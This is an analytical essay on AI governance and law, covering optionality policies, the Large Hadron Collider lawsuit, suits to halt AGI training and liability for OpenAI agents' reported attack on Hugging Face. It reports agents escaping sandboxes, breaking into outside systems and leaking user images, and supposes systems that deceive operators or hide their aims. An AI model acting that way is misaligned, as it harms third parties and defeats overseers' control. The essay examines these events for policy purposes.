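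- **Reports and audits.** Companies would publish some safety information and send more sensitive details to a government agency. Auditors would then check whether companies followed their own plans. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. The companies didn't object to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it.
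- **Whistleblower protection.** An employee could report a serious danger even if the company had broken no law. This matters because much of what could go wrong is legal. Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have released a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview without warning anyone.
- **Testing and staff.** Britain's AI Security Institute, which observed GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks, receives about ten times as much money as its US counterpart. The United States could also keep a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts to call on in an emergency.
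- **Security.** Government would write standards to protect model weights from theft. The standards would be voluntary, though it could require companies to meet them to win federal contracts.

The word "radical" refers to how much governments should be willing to spend, which is "an extraordinary amount of money, effort, and political capital" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 456*). Winter and Bullock argue that the stakes are so large that a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would still be justified many times over. That reasoning would justify almost any programme, but they hardly need it, because having five companies send a few emails would be worthwhile at much lower stakes.

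The claim that the measures would barely burden companies is convincing for reporting but less so for security, because protecting a model from a determined foreign intelligence service is expensive. If the standards stay voluntary, a company racing its competitors has a strong reason to put off the costly parts.

### The four policies in two worlds

Suppose a government chooses one of these policies at the end of 2026. In one scenario, a company builds AGI at the end of 2028, and in the other, nobody does until 2050. In both, the first AGI is dangerous unless its developer takes expensive precautions.

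| Policy | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Some defences are ready but most are unfinished. | Society has had over two decades to strengthen its defences, with few needless restrictions. |
| Market | The company alone decides whether to take precautions. | People have enjoyed the benefits of AI sooner, but government may be no better prepared than in 2026. |
| Precaution | Government can stop the project, if officials recognise the danger and foreign developers stop too. | Patients and businesses may have waited decades for useful systems. |
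| Radical optionality | Officials may know about the danger but lack the power to stop it. | Taxpayers have paid for an agency that had no AGI to oversee but has experienced staff. |

If precaution cost $10 billion a year starting in 2027, the total would be $20 billion by the end of 2028 and $240 billion by the end of 2050. A generously funded testing agency, at $500 million a year, would cost $1 billion and $12 billion over the same periods. The extra $19 billion for precaution would be a bargain if dangerous systems arrived in 2028 and precaution prevented millions of deaths. If they arrived in 2050, most of the $240 billion would have bought protection against systems that did not yet exist.

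A government can change its policy during the 24 years. It could start with licences and relax them in 2032, or start with an agency and introduce licences once the danger was clearer. Optionality is meant to make such changes easier, and an expert agency would help with both. But a long quiet period would strain the agency too, and optionality works well in the 2050 scenario only if the agency stays funded. After fifteen years without a catastrophe, a legislature might cut the agency's budget, and its best engineers might leave for work that seemed more useful.

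### If AGI comes in two years

Winter and Bullock's first and fourth assumptions are in tension, because if capacity takes years to build and AGI arrives in two, a programme that starts now will be unfinished when governments need it. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* makes a similar objection to Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wants transparency laws first and stricter rules later but expects powerful AI within a year or two. California passed SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, in September 2025, 34 months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. If the next law took as long, counting from the end of 2026, it would pass in October 2029, ten months after AGI arrived in the 2028 world.

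Some measures work faster than others. A whistleblower law protects employees from the day it takes effect. A reporting duty covers a few companies that already have the information. The United States already has a testing body that could use more funding. If OpenAI had been required to report what its staff saw in May 2026, officials could have learned of it about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, though inexperienced officials might have missed its meaning, as OpenAI's security team did.

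Even well-informed officials would need the power to act. Winter and Bullock don't recommend broader emergency powers, because a government could abuse them. They cite a contract dispute in which, in their view, the US defence department used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic for its negotiating position. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, doubts that even their milder measures are safe, since a motivated government can stretch a power beyond what its drafters imagined. Caution about emergency powers makes sense if legislators have until 2050 to debate them, but if they have only two years, officials who receive an alarming report could have only older laws to rely on.

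One of Winter and Bullock's suggestions, the if-then rule, could partly fill this gap. A legislature passes a strict requirement now, but it takes effect only when a specified event occurs. Suppose that in April 2026 Congress had required government testing before the release of any model that its developer placed at the top level of cyber risk. GPT-6 Astra would have triggered the rule in September. In the 2050 world, the same rule might have imposed almost no burden for years. The trigger is the difficult part, because a developer that classifies its own models would have a reason to classify them lower. The government would therefore need its own testers. Even then, tests can stop working just when they are needed, as METR's did for the longest tasks.

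*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests that planners can prepare without predicting when AGI will arrive, by deciding what a government must be able to do in a wide range of crises and then building those abilities. The usual approach is to rank risks by likelihood, and Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. A government that followed that procedure strictly would start planning for AGI only two years before it arrived, which is too late if Winter and Bullock are right about lead times.

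Optionality would therefore help in the 2028 world, but anyone who thinks that world is likely should want more. They have good reason to want if-then rules now, and perhaps licences as well. They should still want the agency, because someone has to judge whether a trigger has been met or a licence is deserved.

### Whether the approach suits industry

Some people are suspicious of optionality because it currently requires very little of AI companies. *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, covers this concern in a conversation with Bullock. Clark, whose company would have to comply, endorses every recommendation. OpenAI has also proposed a larger role for the US testing body, and some leading companies have asked for compulsory audits.

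Winter and Bullock write that for-profit companies put shareholders before the public, that attempts to change this through corporate structure have "failed spectacularly", and that capable public institutions have to bring shareholders' and the public's interests closer together. To people who want stricter rules, they say that these measures can pass now and that supporters can still campaign for more. Bullock (2026) adds that companies have a selfish reason to support the measures, because if the public suddenly demands regulation, a competent agency is likely to produce a more targeted law than a panicked agency would.

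This reply is weakest in assuming that light rules don't reduce the demand for heavier ones. A legislature that has passed a reporting law may think it has dealt with AI, and companies can encourage that belief. Still, industry support is poor evidence that the measures are useless, since a company can favour audits because they would also expose careless competitors. If-then rules would better test how far that support goes, because a company that agreed to one would be accepting a real restriction on its future models.

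## How existing law handles two test cases

Someone might ask a court to stop a company from beginning a dangerous training run. If a company's AI agents had already done harm, the victim might sue, or a prosecutor might bring charges. American lawyers can reason from real cases of both kinds. In 2008 two men sued to stop a physics experiment that they feared would destroy the Earth, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

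### The suit against the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider is a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border in which physicists smash subatomic particles together. It belongs to CERN, an organisation that had 20 European member states in 2008. In March of that year, before the machine started up, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued CERN and several US agencies in Hawaii, where both men lived. They feared that the collisions would either create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth or start one of two runaway reactions involving exotic particles.

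The plaintiffs sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of any "major Federal action" before going ahead. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii decided that American help with the collider was not a major federal action. The United States had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, about 9%, and had no vote on CERN's council. Judge Helen Gillmor wrote that the debate over the collider "is of concern to more than just the physicists", but that Congress had not passed the act to let people hold such debates in court.

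Wagner appealed and lost again, on a different ground. The Ninth Circuit, in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), held that he lacked standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. A plaintiff must show an injury or a credible threat of one, a causal link between the injury and the conduct he is challenging, and a likelihood that the court's order would remedy it. Wagner failed on all three. The court called his fear speculative. The US government did not run the collider, so its failure to write an environmental study could not cause the destruction of the Earth. CERN did run it, but Wagner had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so a ruling in his favour would not have affected it.

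According to Tan, an editor at a technology law journal, the government had also argued that the injury was not personal to the plaintiffs, because the collider could harm them only by destroying the whole world. The argument sounds absurd, since the plaintiffs would still die. It reflects the idea that complaints everyone shares belong in politics, though the Supreme Court has accepted some widely shared injuries when they are concrete. Neither court ruled on this argument or decided whether the collider was safe.

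### Weighing the end of the world

In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) asks what a judge should have done if the plaintiffs had overcome these barriers. They would have wanted a preliminary injunction, which halts an activity until the trial ends, possibly for years. Courts consider how likely plaintiffs are to win and how badly they need protection in the meantime. Under the version of the test most favourable to plaintiffs, they only have to raise "serious questions" and show that the hardships tip "sharply" in their favour.

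Stopping the collider would have idled thousands of people and delayed great discoveries, but those harms are trivial compared with the loss of the planet. The balance of hardships will therefore always favour a plaintiff who predicts the end of the world, so the judge must decide whether that plaintiff has raised serious questions. A judge can't check the physics, and the hearing may come only ten days after the defendant learns of the request. The judge can't easily rely on experts either. The Supreme Court tells judges to screen scientific testimony by asking, among other things, whether anyone can test the theory and whether other scientists accept it. But the only full test of the black-hole theory was to run the collider. Most physicists rejected the theory, but many of them had careers to protect, since CERN claimed that half the world's particle physicists used its facilities.

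The expected-loss calculation doesn't help either. If the loss is infinite, the result depends on whether its probability is exactly zero or merely tiny, and CERN's defenders had written that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which could mean one or the other. Using finite numbers is little better. Johnson redid Posner's cost-benefit analysis of an older collider on Long Island with different guesses for the value of the research and the value of a life.

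| | Posner | Johnson |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the research | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Cost of building and running the collider | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Loss if humanity dies out | $500 trillion | $180 trillion |
| Chance of that over ten years | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Net benefit | −$100 million | +$1.1 billion |

Johnson seems to have left out a doubling that Posner used to account for future lives. With the doubling, the net benefit would be about $950 million, which still supports Johnson's point that equally plausible guesses can turn a project that should stop into one that should go ahead. Tort law could even value extinction at zero, because it generally awards nothing for death itself, only for losses such as those of surviving relatives, and extinction would leave no relatives to compensate.

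Courts sometimes stop a danger before anyone gets hurt. In a 1946 case that Johnson considers the closest precedent, a railway sued a coal company that was removing the underground pillars supporting a mountainside above its track. The trial judge thought a landslide was unlikely to hit a train. The appeals court reversed him, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". But everyone knew that a mountainside can slide and wreck a train, whereas the plaintiffs in the collider case could not show that the danger they feared was physically possible. Federal courts have also become stricter since the railway case. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs who want a preliminary injunction to show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible.

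Johnson proposes that judges examine the scientists instead of the science. A judge can ask how new the theory is, how often such experts make mistakes, whether the organisation discourages dissent and who stands to gain. CERN did badly on the first question because, by Johnson's account, physicists had twice abandoned an argument for the collider's safety since 1999 and were relying on a third. The collider has since run for years without causing a catastrophe, so a project can do poorly on Johnson's questions and still be safe.

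### A suit to stop an AGI training run

Suppose that in 2027 a nurse in Oregon sues an American AI company in federal court to stop a training run that she fears will produce an AGI nobody can control.

She would have a better case than Wagner, partly because the company runs the project itself and an American court can give it orders. She would also have better witnesses, since CERN's scientists insisted there was no danger, whereas senior people at OpenAI have said there is. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* collects several of their statements from September 2026. Christiano said that OpenAI was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. Altman told the UN Security Council that the company "should not train models" without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. US courts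 usually let a plaintiff use a defendant's own statements against it, so she would depend less on outside experts. AI agents have also already attacked real companies, whereas no collider had ever made even a harmless black hole. Johnson's questions about organisational culture would be awkward for OpenAI, whose staff missed warnings for weeks.

However, the evidence doesn't show that the harm she fears is likely. No agent has caused mass death or kept running after a determined effort to shut it down. Expert estimates of catastrophe mostly concern AI in general over several years, but she is suing over a single training run. If 50 large training runs shared a total risk of 10% equally, each would carry a risk of about 0.2%. A judge who requires likely harm would refuse an injunction at either level of risk. Johnson's method may convince a judge to distrust the company's claim that the risk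 is tiny, but it doesn't provide another estimate.

Environmental groups have sometimes won standing over small risks. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington let one group challenge a rule that slightly raised the risk of skin cancer, because two to four of its nearly half a million members would probably develop the disease as a result. Three years later, in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, the Supreme Court rejected a similar statistical argument. Mank (2011) considers whether the cancer ruling survives that decision, and has argued elsewhere that a "realistic threat" of harm would be a better test. Even if the ruling survives, it would not help the nurse. A larger group is more likely to include someone who gets cancer, but extinction would kill every member, so a larger group is no more likely to include a victim.

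The company would also argue that stopping it is pointless because a rival would train a similar system a few months later. The nurse would still have to point to a law that the company is breaking. The environmental statute in the collider case binds federal agencies, not private firms, and courts very rarely forbid an activity only because it is careless. Johnson remarks that if a binding safety standard for accelerators had existed and CERN had violated it, an injunction would have been easy to get. The same is true of AI, because a judge is badly placed to decide whether a training run might end the world but can decide whether a company carried out a test that a statute required.

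### Extinction risk in real lawsuits

The risk of human extinction from AI has already come up in American courts, usually alongside more ordinary complaints. According to Courthouse News, plaintiffs in a 2023 class action against OpenAI that also dealt with privacy claimed that some experts consider the danger greater than that of the Manhattan Project.

The closest case to the nurse's is *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, which also heard the collider case. Tamlyn Hunt, who has a law degree and represented himself, sued to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company adopted certain safety measures. MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025) reports his claim that the products posed an "imminent and potentially irreversible" risk to residents. The court dismissed the suit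 in September 2025. The precedents listed for the case suggest that the reason was lack of standing, since several hold that neither expertise nor broad concern gives a person the necessary stake. In 2026 even the federal government failed this test. It lost a case against Hawaii over the state's plan to sue oil companies, because the harm it predicted was hypothetical, according to the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General (2026).

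Florida avoids the problem because state law authorises its Attorney General to enforce consumer-protection law in the public interest, without an injury of his own. Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge returned it to state court, where federal standing rules don't apply. On 28 September, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction against developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval. His motion refers to OpenAI's "potentially civilization-ending endeavors", as quoted in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

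The motion also describes this as a rare case in which the defendants "have publicly endorsed" the injunction, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. That is an exaggeration, because OpenAI has asked for rules that cover the whole industry and has not agreed to an order that would restrain it alone. Much of the case also concerns harms short of catastrophe, including the collection of children's data and a university shooting whose suspect had used ChatGPT. A judge could grant those parts of the motion without deciding whether AI threatens civilisation. The order probably could not stop training in other states, because the Florida statute provides for injunctions that are effective within Florida. FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* lists the motion as still undecided.

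### Whether the attack on Hugging Face was a crime

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. A prosecutor would have a simple case against an OpenAI employee who broke into Hugging Face on purpose, but nothing made public suggests that any employee wanted the attack to happen. A company normally commits a crime through the people who work for it, so a case against OpenAI would need someone there who had the required intent. At least one AI agent's written reasoning noted that the attack was arguably unauthorised, but no US court appears to have treated a model's reasoning as its developer's intent.

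California's hacking law, section 502 of its Penal Code, is somewhat broader. It covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. A developer could therefore break this law if it knew that its agent was accessing a computer without permission, even if it didn't want that to happen. The escapes that one OpenAI team saw in May are good evidence that the company knew agents could get out, but that is different from knowing that they were inside Hugging Face's servers.

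Knowledge should be easier to prove in later cases. By 25 September there were several dozen known incidents, including attempts on the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to the Florida motion as quoted in National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026). A developer that restarted the same agents without closing the same gaps could hardly claim that another break-in was unexpected.

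By early October no prosecutor appeared to have charged OpenAI or its staff over the hacking. Uthmeier is conducting a criminal investigation into the company, but it concerns the university shooting. In September he called for a new law to punish corporations whose chatbots engage in criminal activity, which suggests he doubts existing law is enough.

### What Hugging Face could recover

Hugging Face could sue for negligence without proving that anyone at OpenAI intended or knew about the attack. It would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a loss the law allows it to recover.

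It would have a strong argument on duty and breach. A company that trains agents to hack can foresee that they might hack outsiders. A complaint alleges that OpenAI disabled its cyber safety filters and then supervised the agents poorly, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. Disabling the filters was not necessarily careless, because a tester can't find out how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. A better criticism is that OpenAI resumed the tests in July after agents had already escaped their sandboxes.

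Causation looks manageable too. OpenAI could point out that its agents used login credentials that Hugging Face's users had left exposed, or blame Hugging Face's own security, but California courts normally reduce a careless victim's damages rather than reject the claim. OpenAI also couldn't argue that its agents acted alone, because section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026, bars developers from claiming in their defense that their AI "autonomously caused the harm".

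Loss is the hardest part. The agents took a limited amount of private data, so Hugging Face's losses are probably mostly staff time, investigators' fees and perhaps some lost business. California courts generally don't compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases unless someone also suffered an injury or damage to property. California's hacking law lets the owner of a computer recover the cost of checking what an intruder changed, but the owner has to prove that the defendant acted knowingly. The federal hacking statute also allows civil suits, but not over negligently designed software. Hugging Face might therefore prove carelessness and still not recover its losses, because it may not be able to prove the knowledge that the California hacking law requires.

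If agents had shut down a hospital and patients had died, the patients' families would not have this difficulty, because negligence law compensates people for the wrongful death of a relative.

Private law also depends on a victim who wants to sue. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to deal with the breach and had not sued by early October. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in July that the industry would solve AI safety "in the open, collaboratively".

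### A lawsuit by a bystander

Instead, a nonprofit that was not a victim of the attack, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued in San Francisco on 29 September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the suit appears to be the first public case to seek to hold an AI developer liable for harm by rogue systems. LASST claims that OpenAI broke California's hacking law and, by doing so, also violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful business practices. It doesn't ask for damages, but for an order forbidding OpenAI, including its agents, from accessing other people's computers without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

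To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the attack, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. That argument has some support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association had spent staff time responding to the insurer's policy. But OpenAI can reply that explaining the dangers of AI is LASST's normal work.

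The new section of the Civil Code may also help LASST less than it hopes. It applies when someone accuses an AI system of causing harm "to the plaintiff", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The agents broke into Hugging Face, so the judge would have to decide whether LASST's diverted staff time counts as harm to LASST. The section also only removes a defence, so LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly".

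If LASST gets past these obstacles, it will be asking for a much more modest order than the nurse. OpenAI's agents have broken into outside systems more than once, so the fear of another break-in is not speculative. The order also wouldn't stop OpenAI from doing anything lawful, since it has no right to hack anyone. But OpenAI has already tried and failed to keep its agents contained. An order that only repeats that goal would add the threat of contempt penalties without specifying how to achieve it. LASST also wants the court to require safer development practices, which could achieve more, but a judge would then have to decide what counts as a secure sandbox.

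### What official investigators can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The agency doesn't have to prove intent, and because "likely" injury is enough, it can act before the harm occurs. A law about consumers is an odd fit for an attack on another company's servers, but it fits some of the other incidents better. According to the Florida motion, OpenAI's agents leaked images from ChatGPT users and posted them online. The FTC could also bring a deception case if OpenAI had promised a level of safety that it did not provide. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first violation, but it can obtain an order and then seek fines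 if the company breaks it.

An FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into the attack in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Congress can demand documents and question executives under oath, but it can't convict or fine a company for hacking. Its inquiry could still affect the court cases if it uncovered what OpenAI's managers knew in May and June, the evidence most obviously missing from a claim under California's hacking law.

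## Whether liability and insurance can deter catastrophe

The threat of damages makes a company spend money on safety, but only up to the amount it expects to save. Suppose an AI model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $10 million accident. The company would then pay $100,000 on average. A safeguard that halves the chance saves $50,000 on average, so the company will buy it for $40,000 but not for $60,000. Someone who cared equally about the company and the victims would make the same choice.

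Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants to build AI policy around this effect. The danger from AI is a negative externality, a cost that falls on people outside the deal between a company and its customers. Governments can tax some externalities, such as carbon dioxide, because a ton does about as much damage whoever emits it. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that the danger of a training run is harder to measure, but that AI accidents are more likely than climate damage to have identifiable victims and a traceable cause. Liability also doesn't require officials to know which safeguards work, because developers have to find out themselves or pay for the harm they cause.

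The threat is only as good as the victims' chance of winning in court and the company's ability to pay them.

### Proving that a developer was careless

In a negligence case, the plaintiff usually has to identify something a careful company would have done differently. *Law Proofing the Future* notes that AI's complexity can make the facts too unclear for the plaintiff to do this, even when it seems the developer must have made a mistake.

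Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, sees a deeper gap in what courts examine. When a driver hits someone, the court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to others. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether the developer ran the standard tests but not whether it should have released a model that nobody understands. Since nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe, a company could follow every standard practice, cause a disaster and owe nothing.

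Weil would close the gap with strict liability. People who blast with dynamite or keep tigers must pay for the injuries that result, however careful they were, because the law classes these activities as abnormally dangerous. He wants courts or legislatures to do the same for building powerful AI systems that their makers don't understand.

Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, replies in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence law is broader than Weil thinks. Courts can find that a company was careless to sell a product at all. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court said in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour. Developers instead say that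 they took reasonable precautions, which a jury can test. When a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by stealing or encouraging a user to kill himself, Ramakrishnan would let the jury infer carelessness from the behaviour itself. That would spare plaintiffs much of the expense of finding an expert who understands the model and has no ties to the industry.

His main objection to strict liability is that it ignores benefits to outsiders. Suppose an open-source model helps criminals break into ten networks and helps defenders protect a thousand. Under strict liability, its developer might have to pay for the ten break-ins but would earn nothing for protecting the other networks, so it might never release the model. Weil answers that governments should reward such benefits directly, through grants or prizes, instead of excusing companies from liability for the harm they cause. That is right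 in principle, but a legislature would have to pass the subsidy as well as the liability rule, and an official would have to estimate how many break-ins the model prevented.

A court may also excuse a developer when someone else uses its AI to commit a crime, if the crime was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that AI companies have themselves warned of serious misuse, which makes it hard for them to call it unforeseeable. But some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for crimes the manufacturers could foresee, so the result for AI developers may vary from state to state.

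### When the company can't pay

As *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) explains, the economist Steven Shavell showed that a judgment-proof company, one that can't pay for all the harm it might do, will disregard any liability beyond its assets. In Ramakrishnan's example, a company worth $5 billion, whose model could do $200 billion of damage, can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns are calculated from his figures and assume the company is strictly liable.

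| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Company's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society because its cost and the remaining harm total $400 million, against $2.01 billion for the basic one. But the company counts only the programme's cost and its own expected payment. These total $205 million for the comprehensive programme and $60 million for the basic one, so the company chooses the basic one.

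Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives better incentives here, because a company that takes enough care may owe nothing. On his figures, this works only if the required care isn't too expensive. If juries accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company would adopt it, because $50 million is less than $60 million. Requiring the comprehensive programme instead would reduce safety, because the company would go back to the basic one and risk liability rather than spend $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million.

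The threat of bankruptcy can even make a company more reckless. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing a judgment it can't pay has little to lose from another accident, so it may rush out a risky product in the hope of earning enough to survive. And no liability rule can make anyone pay after a catastrophe that kills everyone or destroys the courts.

### Charging for the catastrophe in advance

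In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risk when they cause smaller accidents. If an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

Suppose a company that can pay at most $20 billion deploys a system with two dangers.

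| Event | Chance | Harm | Expected harm | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 1 in 100 | $10 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Catastrophe | 1 in 1 million | $10 trillion | $10 million | $20,000 |

Under ordinary liability, the company would spend no more than $120,000 on a perfect safeguard worth $10.1 million to society. The company escapes the other $9.98 million, which is part of the expected cost of the catastrophe. To recover that from an accident that happens one time in 100, a court would have to award 100 times as much, or $998 million. The company can afford this, and the prospect of paying it would make a $5 million safeguard well worth buying.

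Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million. This simple version charges too little unless the harm to participants was certain. If that harm had a one in ten chance of happening, a company that imposed a $2 billion risk would have expected to pay only $200 million for it.

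The full formula, in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, corrects for this:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff. N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is all the compensable harm that the company should have expected to cause. In the $20 billion company's case, N is $10 million, CP is $10 million and CT is $100,000. If the last fraction is 1, S is $1 billion. (It is slightly more than $998 million because the formula doesn't deduct the $20,000 that the company could expect to pay for the catastrophe itself.)

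The last fraction adjusts for how closely the accident is related to the catastrophe. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this value across all compensable injuries. A patient the system deceived would therefore receive more than one hurt by an ordinary software error.

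### Whether a court could make such an award

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, which plaintiffs could seldom prove after an AI accident. Weil wants to drop this requirement and says state courts have the power to do so. Ramakrishnan thinks a company that released a model despite a known and serious danger would risk punitive damages even under the current rule.

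The US Constitution is a bigger obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down punitive damages of $145 million in a case where compensation was $1 million. It said that few punitive awards much above nine times compensation would satisfy due process, the guarantee of fair legal treatment, and that the limit may be an equal amount when compensation is substantial. Weil's award in the $20 billion company's case would be about 100 times compensation. An award of nine times compensation would be $90 million, or about 9% of the cost that the company escapes, and an award equal to compensation would recover only 1%.

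Weil notes that some precedents support higher multiples. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld a punitive award of 526 times the compensatory damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage than it did. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the court explained that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts. Nearly all of the harm in an AI catastrophe would fall on other people. A legislature could remove the need to prove malice and give companies fair warning by announcing the formula in advance, but it could not overrule the Supreme Court on what the Constitution requires.

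### If no accident comes first

Even if courts allowed such punitive damages, the awards would deter catastrophe only if smaller accidents, or "warning shots," were much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that with 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times what a company can pay, but with ten, they can cover only ten times that amount. If a company can pay $20 billion, the damages could cover a $10 trillion catastrophe only if there were about 500 warning shots for each one. Covering human extinction, with 8 billion lives valued at $10 million each, would require 4 million.

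Weil concedes the point but sees no strong reason to think that warning shots will be rare. The incidents of 2026 support him so far, but they are less reassuring about a system that hides its aims until it can achieve them, because such a system might not cause any small accidents. If warning shots prove unlikely, Weil would consider requiring developers to get approval before release, as drug companies must.

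A company might also prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. For example, it could train the clinical-trial system never to deceive patients but leave it just as willing to deceive its operators when more was at stake. The formula partly deals with this. If the company cut the chance of the $10 million accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, CT would fall to $10,000 and the award would rise to $10 billion, so the company would still expect to pay about $10 million. But if it cut the chance to 1 in 10,000, the award would be $100 billion, and the company could pay only a fifth of that. Its expected payment would drop to about $2 million, even though the catastrophe was as likely as before. A company could therefore still profit by hiding the problem thoroughly enough.

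### Estimating the risk in court

A jury would have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that didn't happen, and experts disagree widely about how likely one is. Weil suggests that evaluators such as METR could test whether a model can cause particular disasters and how likely it is to try. The jury would then judge what a reasonable developer should have believed when it deployed the model. The jury could use the accident to identify which risks to examine, but the accident shouldn't raise its estimate, because the developer didn't know it would happen.

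Weil has two good replies to people who think juries can't estimate the risk. The first is that regulators also have to estimate it when they write safety rules, at least implicitly, and they have to do so before seeing how the system fails. The second, from the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, is that juries' estimates needn't be accurate as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low, because companies respond to the average award they expect.

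That second reply works only if companies can pay the largest awards. Suppose one jury in 50 awards $49.9 billion and the rest award nothing. The average award is still $998 million, but a company with $20 billion can't pay more than that, so it expects to pay an average of only $400 million. Because experts disagree so much, awards could easily vary this widely.

Liability can also discourage companies from studying the danger. A developer that measures a catastrophic risk creates evidence that future plaintiffs could use against it, and Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying for AI because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. Weil's test covers what the developer *should* have known, so ignorance would be no defence, but a plaintiff would struggle to show what tests would have found if nobody ran them. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures impose extra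 damages on companies that fail to investigate, and make directors personally liable after some catastrophes if their company had hired no independent investigators.

### Races between companies

A company racing its competitors may accept a large expected liability because it expects to gain even more by winning. Weil wants liability to make a developer wait six months for better safety tools if deploying now would carry a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. If every competitor faces the same liability, each loses less by waiting. But an American judgment may not deter a foreign competitor with few assets in the United States, and developers could also move to countries with weaker rules. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, though elsewhere he questions whether the United States and China would agree to one.

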